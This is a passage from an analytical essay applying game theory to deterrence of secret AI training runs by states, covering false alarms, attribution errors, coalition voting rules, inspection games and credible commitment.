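| Chance of a "guilty" reading if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| How often the suspect cheats | 53% | 12% |
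| Probability of guilt after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of guilt after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved test makes fewer errors of both kinds, yet a "guilty" reading now leaves the observer 50% sure that the suspect cheated, which is its threshold for accusing. If the observer accused after every "guilty" reading, the suspect would never gain from cheating, so every such reading would be a false alarm and the observer would do better to ignore it. But if the observer ignored them all, cheating would always benefit the suspect. In equilibrium, the suspect cheats just often enough to bring the observer to its threshold, and the observer accuses after 62% of "guilty" readings.

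Despite its doubts, the observer is much better off. Unaccused cheating falls from 36% of cases to 6%, and wrongful accusations fall from 10% to 5%. With the payoffs O'Neill states, the observer's average result rises from about 0 to 0.77. (His paper prints 0.73 and 0.89, apparently because of a sign error.)

The effect depends on the suspect knowing about the improvement. If it had not known, and had continued to cheat 53% of the time, a "guilty" reading from the improved test would have meant a 90% probability of guilt. An enforcer that hides its new methods may therefore get clearer evidence, but it gives up the deterrence those methods could have provided. O'Neill's example proves only that better monitoring can leave more doubt. He did not design the model to predict how often this happens or how large the effect is.

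An enforcer can be unsure about guilt, which O'Neill calls *ambiguity*, without being unsure about what to do, which he calls *ambivalence*. If its threshold for responding is 90% and the probability of guilt is 50%, it should clearly hold back. Such an enforcer needs what O'Neill calls "sluggish" monitoring, which seldom indicates guilt but is highly credible when it does. His example is a seismic network for detecting nuclear tests. If inspectors also drilled for radioactivity wherever the network registered a suspicious tremor, they would have almost no false alarms, although they might still miss some explosions. For hidden runs, visiting a suspicious building could serve the same purpose as the drilling.

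### When several states must agree

If several parties must approve any action, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the voting rule affects both kinds of error. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a coalition of four states that votes on whether to retaliate for a military attack. His formulas apply equally well to hidden runs. If each of *n* members votes to respond to a real run with probability *d*, and the members vote independently, the chance of at least *k* votes is

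Σ C(*n*, *j*) *d*ʲ (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. Replacing *d* with *a* gives the chance of a wrongful response. The table uses four members with *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05, and a prior of 5%.

| Votes needed | Response to a hidden run | Response to an innocent state | Probability of guilt when the coalition responds |
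|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 18.5% | 22% |
| Two | 97% | 1.4% | 79% |
| Three | 82% | 0.05% | 99% |
| All four | 41% | 0.0006% | 99.97% |

Aambø scores each rule by subtracting the chance of a wrongful response from the chance of a rightful one. Requiring two votes out of four scores highest here, and it usually did best in his own tests of 14 sets of probabilities. He calls this majority rule, although his own definition of a majority requires more than half the votes. He also found that coalitions with equal votes scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.57 for those in which one member decided alone.

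This score gives both errors the same weight and ignores how rare violations are, so it can recommend the wrong rule. Suppose again that *H* = 9*B*. In 10,000 cases with a prior of 5%, a coalition that needed two votes would respond to 486 of the 500 hidden runs but also to 133 innocent states. At nine times the weight, those 133 mistakes would outweigh all the successes. A coalition that needed three votes would do much better, responding to 410 hidden runs and only about 5 innocent states. Requiring unanimity would eliminate nearly all the remaining mistakes, but the coalition would respond to only 205 hidden runs.

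All of these figures assume that members vote to respond whenever their own monitoring raises an alarm. A member that considered only its own alarm would put the probability of guilt at 46%, which is below the 90% threshold, and vote against responding. If all four reasoned this way, the coalition would never respond, even if every member had an alarm. To avoid this, members could share their findings before voting, or treat each vote as a report of the voter's own monitoring. Some might still vote dishonestly to protect a friend or avoid retaliation, a possibility that Aambø's model excludes.

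Aambø also concedes that independent votes are "highly unlikely", because allies share intelligence and influence one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all four members are relying on the same report, and that they vote independently otherwise. When at least three votes are needed, the chance of a wrongful response rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the probability of guilt after a vote to respond falls from 99% to 89%, just short of the threshold. A unanimous vote to respond would then be weaker evidence of guilt than a three-to-one vote, putting the probability of guilt at 83% rather than 98%. This is because members relying on the same report would all vote the same way, so a split vote shows that they were not.

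## When does an error-prone threat still deter?

Suppose a government is tempted to train in secret and knows how often the enforcer's monitoring goes wrong. It would gain *G* from a hidden run and lose *L* if the enforcer responded. We assume for now that the enforcer responds to every alarm, although a real one might hesitate.

If the government cheats, it gains *G* and faces a response with probability *d*, so on average it gets *G* − *dL*. If it complies, it gains nothing and still faces a response with probability *a*, so on average it gets −*aL*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when −*aL* ≥ *G* − *dL*, which rearranges to

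(*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *G*

Only the difference between the two probabilities deters a state from a hidden training run, because the state bears the risk *a* even if it complies. The table uses *G* = 30 and *L* = 100.

| *d* | *a* | Average result of cheating | Average result of complying | (*d* − *a*)*L* | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | −50 | −5 | 75 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | −5 | 25 | No |
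| 0.8 | 0.6 | −50 | −60 | 20 | No |

The second threat fails because the enforcer misses too many hidden runs. Under the third, the enforcer catches as many as in the first row and a cheating state does just as badly, but the threat fails because compliance no longer protects a state. The state expects to lose 60 by obeying and 50 by cheating, so it will cheat.

Raising the false-alarm rate *a* by one percentage point therefore weakens the threat exactly as much as lowering the detection rate *d* by one point. Aambø's score for voting rules is useful here because it equals *d* − *a* for the coalition as a whole, though it could mislead an enforcer weighing an alarm.

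For the coalition of four described earlier, the score is 0.96 if a response requires two votes, 0.82 if it requires three and 0.41 if it requires all four. With *G* = 30 and *L* = 100, a score of 0.3 is enough to deter, so all three rules work. The coalition should then choose unanimity, because any response against a deterred state is wrongful, and unanimity makes wrongful responses rarest. If *G* were 60, requiring unanimity would no longer deter, but requiring three votes would.

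An enforcer with poor monitoring can try to compensate with a harsher response. In the third row, raising *L* to 150 would restore deterrence, but a complying state would then lose 90 on average. If *a* is as high as *d*, no punishment is harsh enough to deter cheating, because cheating doesn't increase the risk of being punished.

The enforcer will rarely know *G*, but it can work out the largest gain its threat would outweigh, which is 75 in the first row. If superintelligence would give one state complete dominance over the rest, a government that expected a hidden run to produce it might consider *G* larger than any loss a rival could inflict. A run that only saved a lagging developer a year would be much easier to deter.

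Making hidden runs more expensive also helps. If tighter control of chips added 10 to the cost of concealment, *G* would fall from 30 to 20, and the second threat in the table would succeed. O'Neill proves that in his model the extra cost always makes cheating less likely, though difficulty can also serve as cover. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators doubted that it was a test because the sea there was too rough for one, and O'Neill asks whether such an unlikely site might have appealed to a state with something to hide.

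### When the innocent lose less than the guilty

So far a response has cost an innocent state as much as a guilty one. If a guilty state loses *L*₁ and an innocent one loses *L*₀, the condition becomes

*dL*₁ − *aL*₀ ≥ *G*

If the third threat, with *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.6, imposed a loss of 100 on the guilty but only 10 on the innocent, the left side would be 80 − 6 = 74. That is almost as much as for the first threat, although the monitoring is as bad as before. An enforcer that can't reduce its false alarms can therefore still deter if it makes them do little harm to the innocent.

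A demand to open a suspicious building hurts a guilty owner more than an innocent one, because the guilty owner loses its secret and faces whatever penalty follows, while the innocent owner loses some privacy and a few days' work. Blowing up the building hurts both about equally, because the chips are worth as much to a lawful owner as to a violator. Sabotage might even hurt the innocent more, since a violator that expects it can spread its work over several sites and keep spare parts, while a lawful company has no reason to prepare. With *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.35, a response that did 100 units of harm to guilty and innocent alike would deter a state with *G* = 30. If the harm to the innocent were 150, the left side would fall from 45 to 27.5, which is below *G*, and the threat would fail.

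Stopping a run also hurts the guilty more than the innocent, because only the guilty have a run to lose. Suppose a response does damage *D* to any state it hits and also ends a hidden run before the state gains anything from it. A guilty state then loses *D* + *G*, an innocent one loses *D*, and the condition becomes

(*d* − *a*)*D* ≥ (1 − *d*)*G*

With the original error rates and *G* = 30, a response that comes in time to stop the run needs to threaten damage of only 8 to deter. If the response came too late to stop the run and could only punish, the threatened damage would have to be 40, five times as much.

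### One computing cluster, several suspects

An enforcer may know that a hidden run exists without knowing whose it is. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, using a model designed for cyberattacks. They distinguish three errors. The first is a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate one. The second is missing a real attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic saboteurs. The third is *misidentification*, in which the victim notices a real attack but blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where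 the intrusions seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, chance gives at most one of several potential attackers an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains by hitting the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough. Each attacker compares its gain with the extra risk that attacking brings. In the symbols used here, it refrains when

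Σ (*dₛ* − *aₛ*)*rₛL* ≥ *G*, summed over every kind of evidence *s*

where *dₛ* is the chance that evidence *s* appears if it attacks, *aₛ* is the chance that it appears if nobody does, and *rₛ* is the chance that the defender retaliates against this attacker on seeing it. If there is only one kind of evidence and retaliation is certain, this is the condition derived above.

The new element is that *rₛ* depends on the other suspects. Suppose inspectors find 20,000 H100s in a rented warehouse and establish that the chips are being used for a forbidden run. Shell companies bought the chips, and any of three states, A, B and C, might be the true owner. The payment records point to the true owner 70% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time. The enforcer responds against a state if it is at least 60% sure that the state owns the chips.

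| Relative likelihood of cheating (A : B : C) | How sure the enforcer is if the records point to A | If they point to B | If they point to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 90% | 48% | 48% |
| 4 : 4 : 1 | 79% | 79% | 37% |

When all three states are equally suspect, the enforcer acts on whatever the records indicate. Once A becomes four times as likely to cheat as the others, records that point to B no longer convince the enforcer, because the cluster could easily be A's. B can then train in secret without facing any response, and the enforcer would blame A 15% of the time. A's aggression has made cheating safer for B, even though B's records are as revealing as before.

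B cannot rely indefinitely on the enforcer suspecting A instead. If B starts to cheat as often as A does, the enforcer becomes 79% sure of B's guilt when the records point to B. B then risks punishment again, while C is even safer than before. Suspicion depends on how likely the suspects are to cheat relative to one another, so they can't all escape it by cheating more. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more often in the new equilibrium.

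The effect may be stronger for hidden runs. In the model, attackers don't care whether others attack, so the encouragement comes only from the change in suspicion. Governments do care about each other's AI projects, so one that believes A is training in secret has a reason to do the same even without that change.

Misidentification can also reduce the protection that compliance offers. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of being blamed for somebody else's cluster, independently of any alarm about its own conduct, and the enforcer responds against it at most once. With *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05, the state faces a response with probability 0.86 if it cheats and 0.335 if it complies. The gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.525, so the threat would no longer deter a state with *G* = 60. If the enforcer instead punished each run separately, the state would face the same risk of punishment for other people's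 clusters whether or not it complied, so its incentive to comply would be unchanged. The model assumes separate punishments, so it omits one way that misidentification could weaken a threat.

In Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model, the best suspects to threaten more are the easiest to deter rather than the most likely culprits. A suspect may be easy to deter because its attacks are easy to trace or because a little more risk would change its mind. With *d* − *a* = 0.75, raising *L* from 100 to 110 would deter a state with *G* = 80 but not one with *G* = 200, however dangerous the second state might be. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they also criticize a focus on China and Russia alone because it tempts other adversaries to become bolder.

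A violator might also plant evidence against another state. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best states to imitate are aggressive ones whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is the most convincing. A state that wanted to disguise its cluster would therefore benefit from buying chips through the dealers that a known smuggling state uses. The disguise would be harder to maintain than a hacker's, because a data center needs a building, a power contract and staff, and the host government can question the people involved.

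### When better information weakens the threat

In the model, some improvements in monitoring always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms is one. Detecting more attacks is another, provided that the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly or that detection has no bearing on identification. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than blaming it on the wrong party, because misidentification does nothing to deter the real attacker and casts doubt on genuine evidence against the party blamed.

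Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case in which Iran must judge whether Israel or Saudi Arabia has attacked it. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who did. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, correctly identifies another third, and mistakes the last third for Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

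Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. At the old rates of attack, evidence against Saudi Arabia would now be right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia can then attack at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so the reliability of the evidence against Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops acting on that too. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

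An enforcer could make the same mistake with computing clusters. A satellite program that found many more clusters but revealed little about who owned them might make the enforcer less willing to blame anyone. Records that tie each chip to its buyer would be a safer investment, because they help identify owners as well as find clusters.

Seeking certainty is the other kind of improvement that can backfire. A second example has only one suspect, which would gain a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation. The defender receives a warning 75% of the time when the suspect has attacked and 25% of the time when it hasn't, and is willing to retaliate once it is 50% sure there was an attack. In equilibrium, the suspect attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of its warnings.

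Now the defender learns to recognize a piece of code that only the suspect uses. It finds the code in a quarter of attacks, while another half produce only the ordinary warning. The suspect responds by attacking a third of the time. The defender finds the code too rarely for that proof alone to deter attacks, and a warning without the code becomes less convincing, because a real attack might have revealed it. The defender therefore retaliates after only a third of its ordinary warnings. Something similar could happen if an enforcer sometimes obtained the logs of a hidden run and came to distrust any alarm without them.

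In both examples, the extra information does harm by making the defender hesitate. If the defender had always retaliated after a warning in the second example, the difference between 75% and 25% would have been more than enough to deter the suspect, both before and after the discovery of the code. As with O'Neill's improved test, the harm occurs only if the suspect knows about the new method.

O'Neill found another way a better test can lead to more cheating. His new test gives a "guilty" reading for 46% of violators instead of 44%, and for 10% of innocent suspects instead of 20%. Because its "guilty" readings are more trustworthy, the observer becomes more cautious about accusing without one. The chance that the observer accuses an innocent suspect falls from 24% to 10%, but the chance that it accuses a violator also falls, from 46.7% to 46.2%, and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% of cases.

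This happens because an innocent suspect in O'Neill's example loses nothing when the observer accuses it, so the large fall in false accusations gives it no new reason to comply. If accusations hurt the innocent as much as the guilty, the same change in accusation rates would have strengthened deterrence considerably by raising *d* − *a* from 0.23 to 0.36. Wrongful responses to suspected hidden runs would usually hurt the innocent suspect, so O'Neill's paradox is less of a worry for enforcers than Baliga and colleagues' two examples.

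Adding milder responses can also weaken a threat. An enforcer that can suspend chip exports may do so in cases where it would otherwise have risked sabotage, because a mistake would do it less harm. If the suspension imposes a loss of 30 on the target instead of 100, the original threat shrinks from 75 to 22.5 and no longer deters a state with *G* = 30. Baliga and colleagues show that gaining a weaker weapon can leave a defender worse off for this reason, whereas gaining a more destructive one always reduces attacks in their model. The second result is a poor argument for threatening missile strikes over hidden runs. The model includes the harm from hitting an innocent party, but it ends with the defender's retaliation and leaves out any war that follows.

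### Better instruments, fewer inspections

Every value of *d* so far is based on the assumption that the enforcer uses its monitoring. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, treats the decision to use it as part of the game. He derives how changes in verification affect both the likelihood of cheating and the use of the technology, and finds several paradoxes, including that the better the technology is, the less often states will use it.

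A simple inspection game shows how this can happen. Suppose each inspection costs the enforcer 5, and catching a violator is worth 100 to it. The suspect again has *G* = 30 and *L* = 100, and inspections never produce false alarms. If an inspection exposes a hidden run half the time, the enforcer has to inspect 60% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat, since 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. If a new method exposes 90% of hidden runs, inspecting 33% of the time is enough. The enforcer has no reason to inspect more often, so a violator's chance of exposure is 30% with either method.

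The new method is still worth having because an inspection is worthwhile only if cheating is likely enough, and the better method lowers that threshold. In equilibrium, the suspect therefore cheats in 5.6% of cases instead of 10%, and the enforcer spends less on inspections. For the deterrence condition, *d* must be the chance that the enforcer inspects multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds something. Estimating *d* from the quality of the instrument alone would give 0.9 instead of 0.3. Similarly, a falling number of inspections may reflect better tools rather than a loss of interest by the enforcer.

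Wittman also asks when an arms control agreement is desirable and what can sustain it without a third party to enforce it. The condition (*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *G* compares cheating with complying but omits the option of withdrawing openly, so it doesn't answer these questions. A state has reason to stay only if it gains more from the agreement than it loses to false alarms and inspections.

Better monitoring can increase the burden on a state that complies. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional measure of assurance about AI may expose valuable secrets, so solving one verification problem can worsen another. Suppose false alarms do an average of 5 units of harm to a complying state, and inspections reveal secrets worth 10 to it. The state will stay in the agreement only if it is worth at least 15. If more intrusive inspections halved the false alarms but doubled the loss of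 secrets, that minimum would rise to 22.5. A state that valued the agreement at 20 would then leave, even though the threat against cheating had become stronger.

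## Would the enforcer act once an alarm sounds?

The deterrence condition (*d* − *a*)*L* ≥ *G* assumes that the enforcer responds to every alarm. An enforcer that decides after each alarm whether to respond is in the position of the observer in O'Neill's model. If its threat deters everyone, every alarm is false and it has no reason to act. But if it ignores alarms, a hidden run is safe, so its rival starts one. Once the rival cheats often enough, the enforcer has a reason to respond again, and cheating no longer benefits the rival.

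Game theorists have studied this circle since the 1960s using *inspection games*, in which an inspector checks whether somebody is keeping to an obligation that they may want to break. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the first models to 1961, when they concerned a ban on nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why the two sides can't settle into fixed choices. The inspector prefers to inspect only if the other party is violating, and that party prefers to violate only if it won't be inspected, so whatever they choose, one of them would have done better to choose differently. For hidden runs, the choice is whether to respond to an alarm rather than whether to inspect.

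### Misses leave the enforcer a reason to respond

The circle depends on false alarms. Suppose monitoring misses half of all hidden runs but never raises a false alarm, so *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0. Every alarm then proves that there is a hidden run. An enforcer that gains by stopping a hidden run will respond even if it has not had an alarm for twenty years. With *G* = 30 and *L* = 100 as before, the rival expects to lose 20 by cheating, so it complies.

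If monitoring were worse and detected only 20% of hidden runs, the rival would gain 10 on average by cheating, so the threat would not deter it. The enforcer would respond less often, but it would still respond to every run it detected, because missing other runs doesn't make a response less attractive.

Now suppose monitoring detects every hidden run but also raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the threat deters the rival, every alarm is false, so the enforcer has no reason to act on one, and the threat loses its power to deter. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would create this problem in principle, but in practice the problem shrinks as the rate falls, because the enforcer then needs only a slight prior suspicion of cheating to take an alarm seriously.

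### How often the rival cheats and the enforcer responds

The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomize. The rival cheats with probability *q*, and the enforcer responds to an alarm with probability *r*. As before, *B* is the benefit of a rightful response and *H* is the harm of a wrongful one.

In any period, a real alarm occurs with probability *qd* and a false one with probability (1 − *q*)*a*. A policy of responding to alarms is therefore worth *qdB* − (1 − *q*)*aH* on average. If this is positive, the enforcer responds to every alarm and the rival does better to comply. If it is negative, the enforcer ignores every alarm and the rival does better to cheat. Neither side has a reason to change only if the value is exactly zero, which happens when

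*q*\* = *aH* / (*aH* + *dB*)

The rival must also be indifferent, or it would not vary its behavior. Since only a share *r* of alarms now brings a response, the deterrence condition becomes (*d* − *a*)*rL* ≥ *G*. The rival is indifferent when the two amounts are equal, which gives

*r*\* = *G* / ((*d* − *a*)*L*)

With *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.05, *G* = 30, *L* = 100 and *H* = *B*, the rival cheats 5.9% of the time and the enforcer responds to 40% of alarms. The rival loses 2 on average whether it cheats or complies. In 10,000 periods, the rival would carry out 588 hidden runs. The enforcer would respond to 188 of them and leave 400 unanswered, and it would also respond 188 times when the rival had complied. If (*d* − *a*)*L* were less than *G*, *r*\* would be above 1, meaning that the rival would cheat even if the enforcer responded to every alarm.

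This result applies even if no government deliberately chooses at random. As in O'Neill's model, the rival's choice only has to look random to an enforcer that doesn't know how much the rival would gain. The rival might be equally unsure how willing the enforcer's cabinet is to act.

The next table keeps *H* = *B* and varies the monitoring.

| *d* | *a* | How often the rival cheats | Share of alarms that bring a response |
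|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 5.9% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.2% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 38% |

Cutting false alarms by 80% reduces cheating by about 80%, while eliminating missed detections reduces it by only about 20%.

The loss *L* does not appear in the formula for *q*\*. If the enforcer doubled the punishment, it would need to respond to only 20% of alarms to keep the rival indifferent, and the rival would cheat as often as before. If the harsher punishment also made a mistake more harmful, cheating would increase. With *H* = 9*B*, the rival cheats 36% of the time, because it knows that the enforcer will respond only when cheating is common enough to justify the risk of punishing an innocent state. An enforcer that decides case by case therefore cannot rely on harsher punishment to make up for poor monitoring, although one that always responds sometimes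 can.

### Announcing a rule in advance

The enforcer is in this position because it chooses after the alarm. Suppose it could instead fix *r* beforehand, let the rival see it, and be unable to change it later. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector becomes a leader by "announcing and committing himself to his strategy" (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). Von Stengel, building on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, shows that when the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain, instead of cheating some of the time.

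If the enforcer commits to responding to 40% of alarms, or very slightly more, cheating is no longer worthwhile and hidden runs fall from 5.9% of periods to none. Wrongful responses rise only from 1.9% of periods to 2%. The enforcer responds to the same share of alarms as it did without the commitment, but now knows that all of them are false.

Over twenty periods, the chance that the enforcer hits an innocent state at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on *H*. If the enforcer loses *B* from each unanswered hidden run, it loses on average 0.059*B* per period without the commitment and 0.02*H* with it. When *H* = *B*, the commitment cuts the loss by two-thirds. The commitment is worthwhile until *H* reaches about three times *B*. Above that, the enforcer would do better to tolerate some cheating.

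Responding to 40% of alarms at random is crude because it treats a faint alarm the same as a strong one. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study an inspector that announces a test specifying which measurements will count as an alarm. In their basic case, the inspector chooses the false-alarm rate at which the inspected party gains no more by cheating than by complying. It uses whichever test with that rate misses the fewest violations.

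For example, suppose monitoring gives each state a score, and the scores of guilty and innocent states follow two bell curves of equal width. The enforcer now treats a score as an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that gives *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05. It could raise the threshold until *d* = 0.30 and *a* = 0.0013, and respond to every remaining alarm. The difference between *d* and *a* would then be about 0.3, just enough to deter a state with *G* = 30 and *L* = 100.

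| Enforcer's policy | How often the rival cheats | Chance of hitting an innocent state in one period | Chance of doing so at least once in twenty periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides after each alarm | 5.9% | 1.9% | 32% |
| Commits to 40% of alarms, chosen at random | 0 | 2% | 33% |
| Commits to every alarm | 0 | 5% | 64% |
| Commits to the strongest evidence only | 0 | 0.13% | 2.6% |

Grading the evidence by strength would help even without a commitment. On the same assumptions, the enforcer would choose to respond only to the strongest evidence, and the rival would cheat 1.2% of the time instead of 5.9%. But the bell curves make this approach look better than it is, because they imply that very strong evidence against an innocent state is extremely rare. A lawful but secret military data center could produce such evidence, and raising the required score would not remove that error.

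Avenhaus and Okada also consider inspections that continue indefinitely. They show that, under certain assumptions about how both sides value time, the inspector can compare procedures by the average time before a compliant party faces a false alarm and the average time before a violator is detected. Under the 40% rule, an innocent state would go 50 periods on average before a wrongful response, and a persistent violator would go about three before detection. If the enforcer committed to responding only to the strongest evidence, the averages would be about 760 periods and just over three.

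A commitment also has to last. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the inspected party can count them. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspected party gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability one-third. If it does inspect then, the inspected party can violate in the second period without risk. An enforcer that relied on one secret way into a rival's computers might have the same problem, since the rival would probably close it after the first use, even if the alarm had been false.

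Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems already announce their procedures in advance. But those procedures cover how inspectors look and when they raise an alarm. Governments decide separately how to respond, and the mathematics doesn't explain why a sovereign government would keep to a rule it had come to regret.

### When even proof is not enough

The calculations so far assume that *B* is positive, meaning that an enforcer certain of a violation would want to act. But the enforcer might not want to, because the violator could retaliate or the run could be so far along that a response would achieve little. *B* would then be zero or negative, and the enforcer would hold back even if monitoring never raised a false alarm.

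The strategist Fred Iklé (1961) addressed this question in *After Detection — What?*, published while governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection would not deter a state that expected to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. A year earlier, in the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he had examined four possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that went further.

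Iklé was pessimistic about most of them. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought that world opinion was weak because people forgot quickly. He also expected that the injured government might not want to jeopardize other long-term policies over a violation that had already happened.

Iklé thought that measures which only restored the earlier situation would be a poor deterrent, because the violator could end up no worse off than if it had complied. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the example used here, monitoring misses 20% of hidden runs, and a missed run gains the violator 30. If the response to a detected run only canceled its gain, cheating would still bring an average gain of 6. Iklé therefore favored punitive measures, but he warned that the injured country would have to make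 a "double sacrifice", spending more on its defense and risking a sharper arms race. An enforcer that answered a hidden run by resuming its own training would face a similar choice.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, described the same difficulty for threats in general. A threat is somewhat implausible from the outset because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make it plausible enough to work. Here the rival has to believe that at least 40% of alarms will bring a response, whatever the enforcer actually intends. *Deterrence and Perception* warns that deterrence can misfire when the two sides differ about how likely a threat is to be carried out. If the enforcer would respond to 60% of alarms but the rival expected 30%, the rival would see the threat as outweighing gains only up to 22.5,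 so it would cheat if *G* = 30.

Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, calculate how much more monitoring a country would need at its ports to make up for a doubtful threat of retaliation. In their model, a defender announces whether it will retaliate if someone tries to smuggle in a nuclear weapon, and decides how many shipping containers to inspect. The smuggler chooses whether to try, and the defender then chooses whether to retaliate. It retaliates only if what it would lose by doing so is less than the reputation it would lose by backing down plus the public approval it would gain by acting.

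Shan and Zhuang use estimates from earlier research that a successful attack is worth $3 trillion to the smuggler, and that retaliation would cost the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a success and up to $50 billion after a foiled attempt. The results below apply their formulas with the full $50 billion, assuming that smuggling one weapon costs $1 billion and that an inspection never misses it.

| When the smuggler expects retaliation | Containers the defender must inspect |
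|---|---|
| After successful and foiled attempts | 27% |
| Only after successful attempts | 95% |
| Never | 99.97% |

The exact percentages are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If retaliation after a success cost the smuggler $2.9 trillion, less than 3% lower, the first figure would rise from 27% to 66%. But Shan and Zhuang prove that, in general, deterrence never takes less inspection when the threat is not credible than when it is, and usually takes more.

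Their defender never mistakes an innocent shipment for a bomb. More monitoring for hidden runs, however, would usually bring more false alarms, so an enforcer could not safely double its searches to make up for doubts about whether it would act. False alarms also expose bluffs, because an enforcer that lets several alarms pass shows its rivals how it behaves, even when nobody has cheated. If monitoring never erred, an enforcer whose threat deterred everyone would never have to show whether it meant it.

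### What could bind the enforcer

A government can sometimes make a threat believable, even one that would hurt it to carry out, by giving up the ability to back down. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work however much it would hurt the person making it, as long as the other side believes it. His example is a pedestrian who stops a truck by walking in front of it. An enforcer could try to commit itself in several ways, but false alarms cause problems for each.

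Reputation is the most familiar. An enforcer that ignores an alarm may find that nobody takes its next threat seriously. Let *K* be what it would lose by holding back, including any approval it would have gained by acting. This changes the equilibrium to

*q*\* = *a*(*H* − *K*) / (*a*(*H* − *K*) + *d*(*B* + *K*))

With *H* = *B* and *K* half as large, cheating falls from 5.9% to 2%. If *K* were at least as large as *H*, the enforcer would respond even to an alarm it knew was false, and the rival would never cheat. But *K* depends on what observers believe. If they think the alarm was probably false, they will see restraint as good judgment, so *K* is smallest when deterrence has been working well. A wrongful response would also damage the enforcer's reputation for accuracy. A government loses no reputation by ignoring an alarm that only its own intelligence service knows about. It could raise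 *K* by publishing every alarm, though this might reveal its sources.

A treaty could make failing to respond to a violation a breach in itself. The parties would agree beforehand what evidence counts and what response it requires, so a member that held back would be breaking its word to the other members as well as to the violator. Roberts describes how arms control treaties acquired review conferences, standing commissions and inspection bodies in the four decades after Iklé's article, with the UN Security Council as the last resort. But these bodies still depended on a few interested governments to mobilize them. A violation often threatened only some of the members. For example, Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's.

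Hidden runs might be different if the members agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that one state's superintelligence would endanger everyone. But a member reluctant to act could still dispute the evidence, and the others would struggle to tell honest doubt from an excuse. The choice of enforcers is also a problem because the United States and China, which would lead the coalition in the MIRI treaty, both have the computing power for a large hidden run and a veto in the Security Council.

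A government could instead delegate the decision to an agency less afraid of responding wrongly. If the government considers a wrongful response nine times as bad as a rightful one is good, its rival cheats 36% of the time. If it delegates to an agency that weighs the two equally, cheating falls to 5.9% with the same monitoring. The agency only has to be less cautious than the government, not reckless. But the rival must also believe that the government won't overrule the agency or dismiss its director when an alarm sounds, and the government has the most reason to intervene when the response is most dangerous.

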